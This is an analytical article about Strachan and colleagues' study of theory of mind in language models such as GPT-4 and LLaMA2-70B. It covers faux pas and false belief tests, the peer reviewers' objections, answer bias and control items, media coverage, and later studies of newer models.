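Reviewer 1 questioned whether GPT-4's answers were mistakes. Someone close to the reviewer had been through almost the same thing as Uncle Tom, with banana cake instead of apple pie. The reviewer thought it "highly questionable" to rely on a test that penalizes a non-committal answer. Strachan and colleagues replied that people's intuitions vary, which makes it all the more important to compare models with large human samples. That is a good reason to report how GPT-4 differed from people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had misread the stories, since readers of the curtains story are never told what Lisa knew.

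### Circular reasons for correct answers

Strachan and colleagues also examined the GPT models' correct answers on the faux pas likelihood test. The models often explained their answers without being asked, and the researchers sorted the answers into four types.

In a full explanation, the model reasons about what would have happened otherwise, for example, that Alice would have been more careful if she had realized that Emma hadn't heard the results. An event explanation relies on an event in the story, such as Becky arriving late to class and missing the news that Simon was ill. Other answers gave no real explanation, and the rest were circular. One circular answer was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment "without realizing that Jill had just purchased them".

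Both GPT models rarely gave full explanations, and their most common kind of elaboration was circular. Strachan and colleagues concluded that some correct answers did not come from correct inference, even though GPT-4's score was perfect.

The circular explanations are weak evidence for this, though. A model's stated reason doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, so GPT-4 may have picked the right option for a good reason and then explained it badly. People might give circular explanations too, since "she didn't realize" is a natural thing to say about Lisa, but no people took the faux pas likelihood test, so we don't know how often they would have.

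If a model noticed the offence but gave a wrong or uncertain answer to the belief question, the researchers asked it for the most likely explanation of the remark. They didn't ask this after a correct answer, because they already knew which explanation the model preferred. But they still didn't know why the model preferred it, and asking every time would have produced explanations for correct answers too.

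Strachan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the models' near-perfect scores on the false belief test. People find this test difficult because they have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. The researchers suggest that a language model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside. If so, a model that scores as well as a person has done an easier task. Strachan and colleagues did not test this possibility.

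### When people fail the control too

Reviewer 2 wanted harder versions of the false belief test and supplied one. In it, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth, who thinks about taking them out but doesn't. After Anna returns, Beth moves the tickets to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. The reviewer admitted that a psychologist skimming the story might make the same mistake.

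Strachan and colleagues decided to find out how people would do on stories like this. They took three false belief stories and altered each in four ways, based on work by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. With the three standard versions, this made 15 items. Each model answered every item 15 times, and 757 people answered one item each. The alterations were:

- The containers are transparent.
- The object is on top of the containers instead of inside them.
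- The person who moves the object tells the absent character about it in advance.
- The question is about the person who moved the object.

All three models did badly on the first three alterations. LLaMA2-70B consistently answered correctly when asked about the person who moved the object. People also failed when the containers were transparent or the object was on top, usually answering that the character would look where they had left it. They did better on the other two.

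The human failures are understandable. A character who comes home to look for a cat may well head for the glass chest where he left it, and notice only on the way that the cat is now in a transparent box. Strachan and colleagues point out that in both alterations that people failed, the character can learn the truth only after returning.

The version in which someone announces the move is better evidence of a difference between people and models, because people did fairly well on it and the models did not. However, its wording is confusing. In one story, Mark calls John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, but the story still includes the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room". A model might fail by taking that statement literally.

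Reviewer 2 was not satisfied and wrote that the models seemed much worse than people on these stories, and that the article had "swept under the rug" the question of whether models and people failed in the same way. Strachan and colleagues had also argued that the altered stories test knowledge of physical objects as well as beliefs. The reviewer answered that the original test does too, since we assume that Sally can't see into a room she has left.

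Later research partly supports Strachan and colleagues on this point. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a 2025 study in which Pi and colleagues eliminated many of the errors that models make on Ullman's stories by spelling out the physical implications, for example that a person can see inside a transparent bag. So at least some of these failures came from gaps in knowledge about objects rather than an inability to track beliefs.

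If Strachan and colleagues had tested only the models, they might have treated every wrong answer on the altered stories as a failure of theory of mind. The human results also matter for LLaMA2-70B's control, which is informative partly because people passed it.

### The reviewers' remaining objections

Reviewer 2 advised against publication in both rounds, partly because the study relied on published tests, which the reviewer called "the lowest bar to clear". We can be fairly sure that a child who works out 241 × 3,728 knows how to multiply, but we can infer little from the same answer given by a machine whose training data contained that calculation 10,000 times.

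Strachan and colleagues replied that they had used several tests, including an irony test that was not publicly available, and had added new stories and variants. Keller and Eisenmann have since repeated the objection that the original tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. They also cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on theory of mind tasks built from scratch.

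However, the problem suspected in LLaMA2-70B is different from memorization. New stories would address the reviewer's multiplication problem, but they would not show whether the model gives the same answer regardless of the story.

Reviewer 2 also called the study a "temporary snapshot" of a field that moves too fast for journals. Strachan and colleagues answered that rapid change makes systematic testing and human comparison more necessary. The reviewer was right about the scores, since results from LLaMA2-70B, a 2023 model, are not a guide to what current models can do. But newer models can also be biased towards one answer, so there is still reason to check their successes.

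Some researchers would go further and replace the tests. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM4AI 2026* that at a workshop in January 2026, Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford called for abandoning inadequate tests and benchmarks.

### A win reported without its control

News coverage didn't always include the control result. Dolan (2024), in *Stunning AI discovery*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, reported that LLaMA2-70B had outperformed humans by "correctly identifying faux pas in nearly all instances". The article describes the faux pas likelihood test and GPT-4's caution, but it doesn't mention the belief likelihood test or the suspected bias. A reader would learn why GPT-4's low score was misleading, but not that LLaMA2-70B's high score might be too.

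In the same article, Strachan told Dolan that the tests rest on assumptions that are fair for people but not for language models, such as "that the subject has a mind in the first place". He said the study measured only performance and was not suited to drawing deep conclusions about the processes inside the models. He also said there was no evidence yet that models could use these inferences to guide their interactions with people, as humans do.

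### Newer tests and newer models

Holl-Etten and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the adult faux pas test, with its ten control stories, in English and German. The results were published in January 2026, but the data were collected in November 2023, so the models are as old as LLaMA2-70B. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the faux pas test. Across the study, up to 42% of its responses contained words such as "maybe", which the researchers counted separately from accuracy. This is consistent with a model that often produces the right explanation without committing to it.

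The controls did little to rule out a fixed answer, though, because all 60 available points came from the ten faux pas stories. A model that always answered "didn't know" could have earned every point for the belief question, as long as it also noticed the faux pas.

False belief tests are easier to balance, because a small change can turn a false belief into a true one. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. In half of them, a character is away when someone moves an object, and so has a false belief about where it is. In the other half, the character is present and knows where it is, so a model that always attributed ignorance would score 50%.

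Trott and colleagues measured how likely each model was to continue the passage with the old location or the new one, and tested whether these probabilities changed with what the character had seen. Like the belief likelihood test, this separates a model's sensitivity to the story from its overall preference for one answer. Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Most of the models were fairly small, and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

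They also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the...". People often use "thinks" when they suspect someone is wrong, and models may learn this association from text. The size of the human effect was well within the range of the models' effects. So a bias towards attributing ignorance or error is not unique to LLaMA2-70B, and the wording of a question can strengthen it.

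Other models show the opposite tendency. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the tested Pythia and OLMo 2 models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, all did best when the character had the same information as the reader.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests larger models on the harder question of what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so a model can't pass by copying a colour or choosing the latest one. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, giving the true colour instead of the believed one. Models with further training to follow instructions began to pass at around 7 billion parameters, and frontier models made no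 errors.

This is much better than the early models did on altered false belief stories. But a model could also pass these items by always choosing the colour that isn't the real one. Ruling that out would take matching items in which the character's belief is true.

Even recent models can do much better when the belief involved is true. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act so that someone would end up with a particular true or false belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times lower when the belief was false. At that ratio, a model that succeeded in 90% of the true-belief tasks would succeed in only about 59% of the false-belief ones. People also found the false-belief tasks harder, so the gap doesn't by itself show a bias peculiar to models.

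A test made up only of false beliefs would expose a model that leans towards reality, but a model that leans towards ignorance would score well on it, so a balanced test is needed to catch both.

None of these studies repeats the belief likelihood test, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models. A rerun would take little work, since the original needed only 270 answers per model. But the six stories have been public since 2024 and may now be in training data, so a good rerun would need new ones.
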